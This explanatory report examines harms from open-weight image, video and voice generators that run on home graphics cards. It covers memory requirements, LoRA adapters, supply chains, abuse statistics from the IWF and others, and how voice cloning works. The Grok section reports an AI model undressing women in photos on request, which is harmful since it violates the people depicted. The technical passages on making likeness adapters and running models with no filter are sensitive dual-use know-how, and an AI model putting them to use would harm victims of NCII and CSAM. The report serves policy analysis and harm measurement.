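# Governing harms from generative models that run on consumer graphics cards

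## How image, video and voice generators run on a home graphics card

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, sometimes together with a photograph, into a new picture. Video and voice generators do the same for moving images and speech. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their best generators on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers publish theirs as files that anyone can download. Since August 2022, these have included photorealistic image generators that run on the graphics card of a gaming computer.

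Artists, advertisers and designers widely use these downloads. Other people use them to imitate voices for fraud, or to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is intimate imagery of an identifiable adult made or shared without that adult's consent. When the generator runs at home, no company receives the request or can refuse it. Efforts to limit the abuse therefore have to target the developer, the sites that distribute the files, the finished images, the hardware or the user. How much each of these can achieve depends on what the files contain and what it takes to run them.

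### Weights and diffusion

A generator consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. The program specifies a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs a huge collection of captioned pictures through the program, measures the error each time and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. What the model can draw is spread across the weights, so nobody can remove one subject by deleting part of the weights file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever its licence says.

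Most open image and video generators are diffusion models. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, credit this design with the jump in picture quality of the early 2020s. During training the developer takes a picture and blends it with random static:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* ranges from nearly 1, which leaves the picture almost clean, to nearly 0, which leaves almost pure static. The network (the part of the program that uses the weights) receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and returns an estimate of the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that estimate and the noise the developer added.

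To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise. It has the network estimate the noise, removes a fraction of it, and repeats. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones fill in the detail. The Flux family of models uses a close variant in which the network estimates the direction from noise to picture. The loop of small steps is the same.

The user's text, or prompt, acts at every step. A second network, the text encoder, converts the words into numbers that the main network takes in along with the noisy picture. Many programs then strengthen the effect by asking for two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference:

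estimate used = estimate without prompt + *s* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A value of *s* above 1 gives pictures that follow the words more closely, at some cost in variety.

Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open-weight model of this kind, works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, because processing every pixel of a large picture at every step would be slow. Compression reduces a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48. This reduction did much to make diffusion practical on home computers. Video models apply the same method to many frames at once, so they need much more time and memory.

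### Starting from a photograph

A generator can make a picture from noise and text alone without involving any real person, but other techniques start with someone's photograph. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) describe three of these techniques in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a paper largely from the UK's AI Security Institute.

- Inpainting replaces one region of a picture. The program keeps everything outside the region, fills the inside with noise and removes the noise so that the new content matches its surroundings. Photo apps use it to erase passers-by, and it can equally replace clothing.
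- Style transfer redraws the whole picture in another manner, such as that of a particular painter.
- Face swapping puts one person's face into another picture or video. Early programs located the eyes, nose and mouth and stretched the face to fit. Later ones learn a representation of the face and redraw it in the lighting of the new scene, consistently from frame to frame.

A nudification tool, which turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude or sexual one, can use any of these techniques. The choice of technique matters legally. Mai and colleagues point out that a face swap or inpainted image may contain the person's real likeness by construction, whereas a picture generated from nothing leaves open whether it depicts anybody at all. The choice also affects safeguards. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) examined open face-swapping programs that take only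 a photograph and no prompt, so a filter for forbidden words has no text to check.

Newer models combine image generation and editing in one file. FLUX 3 Image Klein, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in October 2026, accepts a written instruction, up to ten reference images and a box that confines the change to one area, according to the company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026). A few years earlier, users generally had to train a model on photographs of a person to get consistent pictures of them. Reference images often make that training unnecessary.

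A voice model turns a short recording of a speaker into a set of numbers that represents the sound of the voice, then uses those numbers to generate speech in that voice from any new text. The model's weights do not change, so copying another speaker takes only another recording.

### Fitting a model into video memory

A graphics card carries out thousands of multiplications at the same moment, but only on numbers it can fetch quickly, which in practice means numbers in its own memory, or VRAM. Cards for home use mostly have between 8 and 32 GB. The space that the weights take up is simple to work out:

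memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

FLUX.1, the first Flux model, has 12 billion parameters, or weights, according to a guide from the University of Virginia. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so the model needs 24 GB, all the memory on a top gaming card of its day. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, which reduces the requirement to 12 GB at 8 bits and 6 GB at 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and keeps a scale factor for each block, which adds slightly to the memory needed.

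Developers now do this work themselves. Klein has 5.6 billion parameters, and Black Forest Labs gives its size as 11.2 GB at 16 bits and 5.6 GB at 8 bits, as the formula predicts. An 8-bit build runs on cards with 8 GB. A faster version, which needs 16 steps instead of the base model's 50, makes a one-megapixel image in about four seconds on an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, and in under nine seconds on the mid-range RTX 4070.

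The formula gives only a minimum, because the text encoder and the intermediate results also need memory. When the 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 came out, NVIDIA said 8-bit storage cut its VRAM use by 40%, less than the 50% the weights alone would suggest. A text encoder can be nearly as large as the image model. For H3-Image, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, Pinggy's *Best Open-Weight AI Image Models to Self-Host in 2026, Ranked* (2026) lists 68.65 GB for the image model and 66.7 GB for the encoder.

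A model too big for the card's memory can still run on it. NVIDIA (2026) published a method, known as offloading, that keeps most of the weights of its video model Cosmos 3 Nano in the computer's ordinary memory and sends each piece to the card when it is needed for the calculation. The model has 16 billion parameters, which take up 32 GB at 16 bits each, yet it ran on a 12 GB RTX 5070 and used at most 9.94 GiB of the card's memory.

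Generating video on a 12 GB card is slow. A 720p clip of about eight seconds took 2,624.9 seconds, or about 44 minutes. A Korean summary of the work, *12GB GPU에서 Cosmos 3 Nano 실행* (2026), gives 849.5 seconds for the same clip at 480p, and 1,016.7 seconds at 720p on an RTX 5090 with 32 GB. The test machines had about 128 GB of ordinary memory, far more than most home computers, though NVIDIA did not establish the minimum needed. The size of the card therefore affects how long a user waits more than what the user can make. Quantisation seems to reduce quality only slightly here too, since the 8-bit version of Cosmos came close to the 16-bit one on most of the quality measures in the Korean summary.

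### Adapters

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning every weight takes far more memory than running the model, because the training program must also store, for each weight, a correction and, with the usual method, two running averages of past corrections. At 32 bits each, the averages alone take 96 GB for a model with 12 billion weights.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. A model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

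new weights = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many as W. The rank limits how complicated a change the adapter can make, but adding one face or drawing style is a simple enough change to fit. If a model had 200 matrices of this size, the adapter would hold 26 million numbers and take up about 52 MB. The base model, which is the general model that the developer released, takes up many gigabytes.

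Hawkins and colleagues found that an adapter depicting a particular person can be made in about 15 minutes with as few as 20 images and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants depicting identifiable people, most of them adapters.

An adapter does nothing without its base model, but someone can post the adapter without including the base model, and the base model's own page shows no change. Because adapters are added to W, a user can load several at once, such as one for a person and one for a style of painting. An adapter fits only the model it was trained for, or a close relative, so a base model with a large library of adapters stays useful after better models appear. Pinggy's ranking still recommends Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is from an earlier generation than most of its list, to people whose adapters depend on it.

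### Releases from 2017 to late 2026

Open face-swapping programs have circulated since 2017. Ding and Suresh describe them as developing separately from the large text-guided models, with volunteers building them on much smaller datasets and viewers often able to tell that the results are fake. General image generators of the time could not reliably produce a photorealistic person. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, date the change to 2022. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April but did not release its weights. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights and a sexual-content filter that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that taught a model a new subject from three to five pictures, followed in September.

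Black Forest Labs launched in August 2024 with FLUX.1. Its founders had worked on Stable Diffusion, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). The company released FLUX.2 in November 2025. That model's 32 billion parameters need 16 GB at 4 bits by the formula above. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics cards, reports about 19 GB in practice with the text encoder offloaded.

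Video went through the same change in 2025, a year that Kamachee and colleagues compare with 2022 for still images. They name Wan 2.x, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the leading open-weight family for sexual video. Thunder Compute says the smaller Wan 2.2 model needs about 8 GB of graphics memory and the larger one over 40 GB for full-quality 720p video.

Since then open video models have nearly caught up with closed ones. In August 2026 MiniMax released the weights of its video model H3, which generates clips of four to 15 seconds with stereo sound. It became the first open model to lead a video ranking, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model*. In blind comparisons by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, H3 came first in video editing, second in text-to-video generation and third in animating a still image. MiniMax held back the part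 that produces its highest resolution, so at home H3 stops at 768p. Lowering the precision shrinks the files from 123.6 GB to 42.5 GB, according to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to models. A 12 GB card can then run them with offloading. Comfy Org's *MiniMax H3 Day-0 Support in ComfyUI* lists the RTX 3060, a card from 2021, as sufficient. In November at least one open-weight model still ranked among the top three for video, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

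For still images the gap is wider. The Chinese technology site ifanr reported in *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026) that H3-Image led the open-weight models in both generation and editing in November 2026. Pinggy gives H3-Image a generation score of 1,066 on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The best closed model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, scores 1,195 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*. If the two scores share one scale, people shown a picture from each model would prefer the closed model's about two times in three. That lead matters to an advertiser choosing a supplier, but much less for abuse, since Ding and Suresh stress that even an obviously fake intimate image harms the person it depicts.

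| Model and developer | Produces | Parameters | Memory needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Image Klein (Black Forest Labs) | Images, edits | 5.6 billion | 8 GB card, 8-bit build | Black Forest Labs |
| Z-Image Turbo (Alibaba) | Images | 6 billion | 16 GB card | Pinggy |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba) | Images, edits | 7 billion | 14 GB at 16 bits by the formula, without text encoder; less with offloading | Pinggy |
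| H3-Image (MiniMax) | Images, edits | Not listed | 135 GB download; VRAM varies with resolution, precision and offloading | Pinggy |
| Wan 2.2, smaller (Alibaba) | Video | 5 billion | About 8 GB at 8 bits | Thunder Compute |
| Wan 2.2, larger (Alibaba) | Video | 14 billion | Over 40 GB for full-quality 720p | Thunder Compute |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | Video, sound | 16 billion | 12 GB card with offloading | NVIDIA |
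| H3 (MiniMax) | Video with sound, video edits | 33 billion | 12 GB card with offloading | Atlas Cloud |

### From the developer to the user

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain that begins with a developer, who trains a base model and uploads the weights to a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Modifiers download the weights, compress or fine-tune them, and upload the result, which others may modify again. Some people build apps on these versions, and others run them at home. Home users can also download the base model directly from the hosting site.

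H3 went down this chain within days. MiniMax announced the model on 31 July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 3 August. ComfyUI, a free program for running such models, supported it the same day, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Open Weights Land With Native ComfyUI Support* (2026). Users were already posting smaller versions for home cards, some at 2 or 3 bits per weight, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Community Quants* (2026). Comfy Org, the company behind ComfyUI, offers a set of files titled *MiniMax H3* that includes a text encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family, converted from a compressed copy that another user had posted. A person who downloads that set receives work from at least four parties, including MiniMax.

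Kamachee and colleagues call developers and large hosting sites the bottlenecks of the chain because they are few, while modifiers and users are many. That is persuasive for models nobody has released yet. Developers and hosting sites have less control over a model already in circulation, because anyone who downloads it has a complete copy that they can post elsewhere.

Licences are passed along with model files but do little to control what people do with them. Pinggy notes that H3-Image's licence excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Someone in London who downloads the model anyway breaches the licence, but the model works just as well. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for open weights. A licence has more force against a company that sells a product under its own name and has something to lose in court.

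### Three routes of use

A person can get a generated image in three ways, which differ in who can see the request and refuse it.

**Local use** means running an open-weight model on one's own card. The prompt, any source photograph and the result all stay on the computer, and the user decides whether any filter runs. Mai and colleagues note that developers can no longer track an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Outsiders can observe its use only indirectly, through download counts, publicly posted adapters and shared images. Local use no longer requires much skill. In *FLUX.2 is now on device* (June 2026), Black Forest Labs announced that a small FLUX.2 model would come installed on a line of ASUS laptops and work without an internet connection.

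**A hosted open-weight service** is a website, app or chat bot whose operator runs an open-weight model on a server, so the user needs no graphics card. The operator receives every prompt and photograph and could screen them, keep records or turn customers away, but nothing in the model forces the operator to do so. Move the Needle reports that Adobe, Canva and Microsoft are among the companies that build on Black Forest Labs' models. Nudification services, some of which use open face-swapping code, work the same way. One audit cited by Mai and colleagues found that 70% of face-swapping services had no technical safeguard against producing nude images.

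**A closed service** runs a model whose weights the developer keeps. For DALL-E 2, an early example, OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and the names of celebrities, checked the finished pictures, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Stable Diffusion, released four months later, became the basis of many tools for making such images. This comparison is imperfect because abuse that stays private leaves little evidence in either case. But the developer of a closed service can correct a failure for every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot do because it cannot recall the copies.

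The route describes how someone uses a model, and the same model can be available by more than one route. Black Forest Labs offers Klein as a download and also sells access to it on its own servers, from $0.009 an image. Mai and colleagues make a related distinction for legal purposes between a model (the trained weights and their structure), a tool (software that users run and configure themselves) and a service (something a third party manages for them).

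Some setups fall between running a model at home and using a company's service. A person who rents a graphics card in a data centre controls the software as they would at home, but the machine's owner has a record of their account and payments. Pinggy notes that ComfyUI, which most people run on their own computers, has optional components that send the request to a company's server. An investigator who finds ComfyUI on a suspect's computer cannot tell from that alone whether the images were made on the suspect's own card or on the server of a company that may have kept a log.

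## Measuring image and video abuse and tracing it to particular models

Researchers cannot see the pictures that people make and keep at home, so they count adapters on hosting sites, search results that mention a model, images that analysts find or children report, and visits to websites. These counts measure different things, and few of them identify the model that made a picture or the machine that ran the model.

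### Models of real people on hosting sites

Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the best-known count of model files, using data up to December 2024. They generated no images and worked only from metadata (the names, tags, descriptions and download totals that a hosting site shows for each model). On Civitai they collected every model whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity", after checking that such models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. They found 34,439 of these models, four in five of them adapters. Together, the models had been downloaded 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022.

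These totals undercount intimate-image abuse because they leave out models without the tag and models that people kept to themselves or shared privately. They also overcount it because a model of an actor can make pictures of that actor fully dressed, and download totals don't show what people made. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw", the usual online label for sexual content. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid the more explicit tags. The share of models intended for sexual use is therefore probably well above what those tags suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

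The Oxford researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name. They dropped little-used models and plain copies of the base models, then labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. About 2,080 depicted a real person, and 96% of those depicted women, judging by the names. On Civitai, models of women accounted for an even larger share of downloads of these models, at 98.4%.

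The same sample links the abuse to particular base models. Stable Diffusion had more variants, but only 7% of them depicted real people, against 29% for Flux. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. A general rise in uploads could also explain this increase, so the share of models depicting real people is better evidence. Among the Flux adapters in the sample, that share climbed steadily after the launch, to 44% in December.

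The often-repeated recipe of 20 images, 24 GB of VRAM and 15 minutes comes from model descriptions and online tutorials, so it is best read as what hobbyists report to be possible. The researchers did not test it, and some of the most popular models used around 200 images.

This way of counting is also going out of date. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, which closed off the main source of data. Where reference photographs have replaced adapters, there is no upload to count. Finding fewer models in a repeat of the study today would therefore be weak evidence of less abuse.

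### Sexual content by video model

Kamachee and colleagues tried to find out which open-weight video models people use most for sexual content. In October 2025 they picked the ten model families that had passed 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face. They then searched for each family's name in three places: six Reddit forums, half of them sexual; the model listings on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models; and the videos on Civitai. For each family they calculated:

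ratio = family's share of all sexual results ÷ family's share of all other results

A ratio above 1 means the family appears more often in sexual content than its general popularity would predict. The table lists the four families that Kamachee and colleagues single out, with the two shares in brackets, sexual content first.

| Model family | Reddit posts | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
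|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 (40.1%, 15.8%) | 1.50 (62.0%, 41.2%) | 1.04 (94.1%, 90.6%) |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 (45.5%, 24.0%) | 0.89 (7.8%, 8.8%) | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 (6.0%, 8.7%) | 0.67 (15.9%, 23.7%) | 1.48 (4.9%, 3.3%) |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 (0.5%, 10.9%) | 2.33 (5.9%, 2.5%) | 0.17 (1.0%, 6.1%) |

Wan 2.x has the highest average ratio and is the only family above 1 in every column. Its ratio in the last column is close to 1 only because people used Wan for nearly every video on the site, sexual or otherwise. Without the shares beside it, that ratio would make Wan look harmless. The evidence against the other families is weaker. Kamachee and colleagues describe HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately used for sexual content, yet each exceeds 1 in only one column and averages below 1 across the three.

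The bigger problem is inferring abuse from sexual content. The measure counts a video of an invented adult the same as a video of a real woman who never agreed to it. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not look for non-consensual material, and assumed that a model popular for sexual content in general is also popular for NCII. They acknowledge that drawn or animated characters could distort the comparison, though they saw no sign that any of the ten families specialised in them. The assumption is reasonable for a general-purpose model such as Wan, but it would fail for a model that hobbyists favour for fictional characters and abusers don't use.

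Searching by name also introduces errors. "Cosmos" and "mochi" are ordinary words as well as model names, and searching for "cosmos" on an AI art forum will probably bring up pictures of outer space, which would make NVIDIA's Cosmos look more wholesome than it is. Reddit also returns old posts, which favours models that have been out for longer. Wan's lead is large and consistent enough to hold despite these errors, but the order of the families below it may not be reliable. The ranking also predates MiniMax's H3.

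### Counts of child sexual abuse imagery

Hotlines for child sexual abuse material work with the images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, has analysts who look at each item and decide whether it is criminal under UK law. In January 2026 it announced a 26,362% rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse, in IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). The arithmetic is correct. Analysts found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025:

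(3,440 − 13) ÷ 13 × 100 = 26,362%

The foundation later revised the 2025 count to 3,443, which gives an increase of 26,385%, the figure Mai and colleagues quote. Because the 2024 count was only 13, the three extra videos raised the increase by 23 percentage points. The percentage mostly reflects how rare these videos were in 2024.

According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, analysts assessed 63,682 criminal videos in 2025, of which 3,443 (about 5%) were made with AI. Of the AI videos, 65% fell into Category A, the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of the other videos.

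The number of AI still images, by contrast, fell by about a third in 2025. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 criminal AI items for 2024 and 2025 together, 8,029 of them from 2025. That leaves 7,007 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. In 2025 analysts recorded 4,586 still images. These made up 1% of all the abuse images recorded that year, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Images and videos together rose by 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*. The 2025 data can therefore support a headline of explosive growth, slow growth or decline, depending on whether the headline is about videos, all items or still images.

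The most likely explanation is that offenders switched from pictures to video once good open-weight video models became available in 2025. Analysts told the IWF that they had seen this happen, but the organisation does not record it systematically. It also warns that its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Large collections can also change the totals substantially. The AI items came from 193 reports in 2024, with about 36 items each, and from 491 reports in 2025, with about 16 each. The number of places where analysts found AI material therefore grew much faster than the number of items.

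The number of still images rose again in the first half of 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 in six months, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Using the annual report's figure of 4,586 for 2025, the increase would be 38%. The rise looks less sudden when compared with 2024, because the six-month count is about nine-tenths of that year's total. At the same pace, 2026 would finish about 80% above 2024. The half-year figures cover only still images, so they don't show whether the growth in video has continued.

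Some AI material must also be missing from the AI totals. Analysts used to recognise generated images by their overly polished look, but the IWF found that this no longer worked in 2025, when many were grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs. An analyst who mistakes a generated image for a photograph still gets it removed, because UK law treats the two alike, but does not record it as AI-generated.

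The main American figures come from the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs. US law requires platforms to report CSAM they become aware of to it. Kamachee and colleagues give 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, a rise of 1,325%. These reports cover generated images as well as other exploitation that involves generative AI, such as grooming guides and nudification apps. A report does not correspond to one image, one child or one offender.

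Reports of CSAM found in training data can inflate the total further. LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the early Stable Diffusion models, was found in December 2023 to contain CSAM. If a company scans such a dataset and reports photographs of real abuse, those reports may count as AI-related even though nobody generated anything. Kamachee and colleagues do not separate such reports from the rest. Reports from one company's scan of a very large dataset could outnumber all the reports about generated images, so a later CyberTipline total is of little use for measuring generation until the number of reports from such scans is known.

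### Who the targets are

On public hosting sites, most targets are famous. Of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models in the Oxford study, 97 depicted women, most of them actresses or musicians. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites earlier research in which 94% of the people in deepfake pornography worked in entertainment.

Figures like these probably reflect sharing more than abuse. Thousands of strangers may want an adapter of a film star, while one of a classmate interests only a handful of people, and its maker has good reason not to post it. Even on Civitai, Hawkins and colleagues found more than 1,000 "celebrity" models tagged as depicting people from Instagram, including one person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

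Discussion forums give a different picture. On one forum, 55.8% of the targets were reportedly not celebrities. The figure probably comes from *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a 2026 study by Chi Cui, Yixin Wu and Yang Zhang of nudification on a large anonymous forum, though that attribution is uncertain. Even if the figure is right, it describes one community, where users may ask others to alter pictures of people they know, and does not represent abuse in general. Other evidence also points to the targeting of people who are not celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues cite the security company ActiveFence, which saw discussion threads about making intimate images of private individuals rise by 400% between 2022 and 2023, a percentage also reported without a baseline count.

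Private targets are most visible in schools. Daffalla and colleagues cite a tally by *Wired* and the publication Indicator of incidents in 90 schools since 2023, involving over 600 students, which counts only cases that became public. Surveys suggest there are many more. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. This is a loose measure of the number of cases, since a whole year group can hear of the same one.

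Children's own reports measure the harm more directly. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. It received 420 reports of apparently faked images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The service records what the child believes happened, so some of those fakes may come from ordinary photo editing.

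The sources differ on how often the people depicted are famous, but they largely agree that most are female. Women were the subjects of 96% of the labelled models in the Oxford study, and girls appeared in 97% of the AI abuse images that the IWF assessed in 2025.

### Home machines, nudification sites and Grok

The share of this abuse that comes from home computers matters because a control on nudification websites does nothing about home users, while a control on downloads may do little about a website that already has its model.

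Website traffic suggests that many people never run a model themselves. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research company Graphika, which counted over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023. Mai and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, that gives a figure of over 40 million a month. The two counts may cover different sites, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. For comparison, the celebrity models in the Oxford study averaged roughly 570,000 downloads a month.

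That gap of about seventy to one gives some indication of how many people are curious, but little indication of how many images they make. Many visitors leave without making anything, and one person may visit several sites, while someone who downloads an adapter can use it a thousand times.

Ordinary phone apps can also be used to make abusive images. Daffalla and colleagues tested whether 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores would refuse nude images, using AI-generated people in place of real ones. They found no technical safeguard in 70% of the apps overall, including 80% of those from Apple's store and 59% of those from Google's. None of the apps described itself as a nudification tool. The audit did not measure how often people abuse the apps.

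Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest evidence that open weights are not the only source of abuse. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok would undress women in photographs posted there on request. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh of 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026. Daffalla and colleagues give an estimated peak of 6,700 an hour before the function went behind a paywall. "Sexualised" covers more than nudity, and a peak hour cannot simply be multiplied into a monthly total. Even so, a closed model without adequate safeguards had produced abuse on a very large scale, and its users needed no graphics card, adapter or skill.

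Kamachee and colleagues had studied Grok only weeks earlier. In their Reddit searches of November 2025, its video generator accounted for 12.7% of the results in sexual forums, but its ratio was only 0.58, well below Wan's. (They give Wan's ratio as 1.39 in this comparison and 2.54 in their main results, without explaining the difference.) The later abuse involved image editing, so it is not strictly comparable with the video results, but the low ratio did not predict it. The ratio reflects how people have used a model so far, and a company can quickly change how people use it by adding a feature or removing a filter.

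People could count Grok's output because users made their requests and received the results in public, so the Grok case doesn't show that closed models now do most of the harm. At four seconds a picture, one top gaming card would match the output of Grok's peak hour, unobserved, in under nine hours.

The evidence linking abuse to open-weight models is strongest for child sexual abuse imagery. IWF analysts report that offenders immediately adopted the open video models of 2025, and that many of the images they see are made with powerful hardware and complicated procedures that can take months to learn. This suggests that offenders are running their own software. But the IWF also describes subscription sites that offer ready-made models of particular children, and its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) finds that single applications now do what used to require several tools and some expertise.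 Skilled home users may be a shrinking part of the problem, even if open-weight models remain central to it.

Whether a model has open weights and whether people run it at home are separate questions, because nudification sites can also run open-weight models. The operator of such a site could download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, and the site hosting the model would record one download. It would also record one download for a hobbyist who never opened the file. Website traffic and download figures therefore can't establish how much of the abuse involves open rather than closed models, or how much happens on home computers rather than servers.

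An image alone is seldom enough to identify the model that made it. Mai and colleagues point out that people who share abusive images rarely disclose how they made them, and that the clues on hosting sites are often self-reported, easy to falsify and may disappear when a model moves to a private channel. Some developers ask for contact details before a download, which records who has the model but not what they do with it.

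The answer would also depend on whether images or victims are counted. One offender with a good graphics card can make tens of thousands of pictures of a few children, while tens of thousands of teenagers can each use a website once, on one classmate. Home machines might then account for most of the images and websites for most of the victims. The number of victims is the relevant count for a regulator trying to protect schoolchildren, and the evidence there points towards websites and apps. For an agency concerned with the most extreme material, the evidence points more towards open-weight models, wherever they run.

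Evidence from seized computers could reduce the uncertainty. Mai and colleagues note that a watermarked image on a suspect's device can show which model produced it, and can help investigators tell whether the suspect made the image or only downloaded it. If police forces recorded this for every case and published the totals, researchers would finally have a figure for home generation, although only among the people police catch.

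## Voice cloning: open models, fraud cases and controls on calls and payments

A cloned voice usually leaves less evidence than a generated image, because most victims hear it once, on a call that nobody records. Investigators can rarely tell which model produced it. But the fraudster still has to reach the victim and collect the money, usually through a phone company and a bank. Those companies can sometimes stop the fraud regardless of which model the caller used.

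### How a few seconds of speech steer a new recording

A recording of speech mixes the words and the speaker's voice in one signal. A cloning model handles the two separately.

1. A network called a speaker encoder converts a short reference recording into the list of numbers that represents the voice, known as an embedding. Its developers trained it to give similar lists to recordings of the same person and different lists to recordings of different people. One person's recordings contain many different words, so the encoder learns to ignore the words and keep what stays constant, such as timbre and accent.
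2. A second network converts the text that the user types into a representation of the sounds to speak.
3. The main network generates speech from both. In training, it received the transcript of a recording together with the speaker's embedding and had to reproduce the recording. The transcript already supplied the words, so the network learned to use the embedding for the voice.
4. A final network turns the result into a sound wave.

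Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested speaker encoders whose lists have between 192 and 512 numbers. To compare two recordings, software calculates the cosine similarity of their lists, e₁ and e₂:

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) ÷ (|e₁| × |e₂|)

A score near 1 means that the encoder represents the voices almost identically. Developers use this score to judge their clones, and banks that accept a voice as a password use the same kind of score to recognise customers.

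Many recent models also place the reference audio itself in front of the new speech and generate a continuation, which keeps details that the embedding loses. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes a video generator that gained voice cloning from one extra layer and a fairly short period of training. It scored higher on voice similarity than five specialised cloning models. A developer who releases a video model without voice cloning therefore can't assume that nobody will add it.

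Longer reference recordings improve voice clones only up to a point. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated clones' similarity to the original voice at 3.87 out of 5 with two seconds of reference audio, 4.02 with six seconds and 4.03 with eight. The Turkish model in *Alania-2* (2026) gained more from extra audio, with similarity rising from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. Most people who post videos of themselves have published that much speech.

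### Open voice models

Voice models are small compared with the image and video models described earlier. BestHub's *8 Must‑Watch Open‑Source TTS Projects for 2026* includes Pocket TTS, which can clone voices and has 100 million parameters, or 0.2 GB at 16 bits each. The larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS is a 4.54 GB download, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The table gives approximate requirements for some of the best-known open models.

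| Model and developer | Reference recording | Memory needed | Safeguard in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba) | 3 seconds | 4.54 GB or 2.52 GB of files, depending on version | None listed |
| Chatterbox (Resemble AI) | 5 to 10 seconds | Card with 4 to 16 GB | Watermark, on by default |
| Zonos v0.1 (Zyphra) | 10 to 30 seconds | 6 GB | None listed |
| GPT-SoVITS (volunteer project) | A few seconds, or a minute or more for fine-tuning | Low; runs on ordinary gaming cards | None listed |
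| VibeVoice-TTS 1.5B (Microsoft) | Short voice sample | 6 GB at 16 bits by the formula | Spoken disclaimer and watermark |

Pinggy's mid-2026 ranking of voice models also includes Mistral's Voxtral TTS, which can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and Fish Audio's S2 Pro, whose licence bars commercial use.

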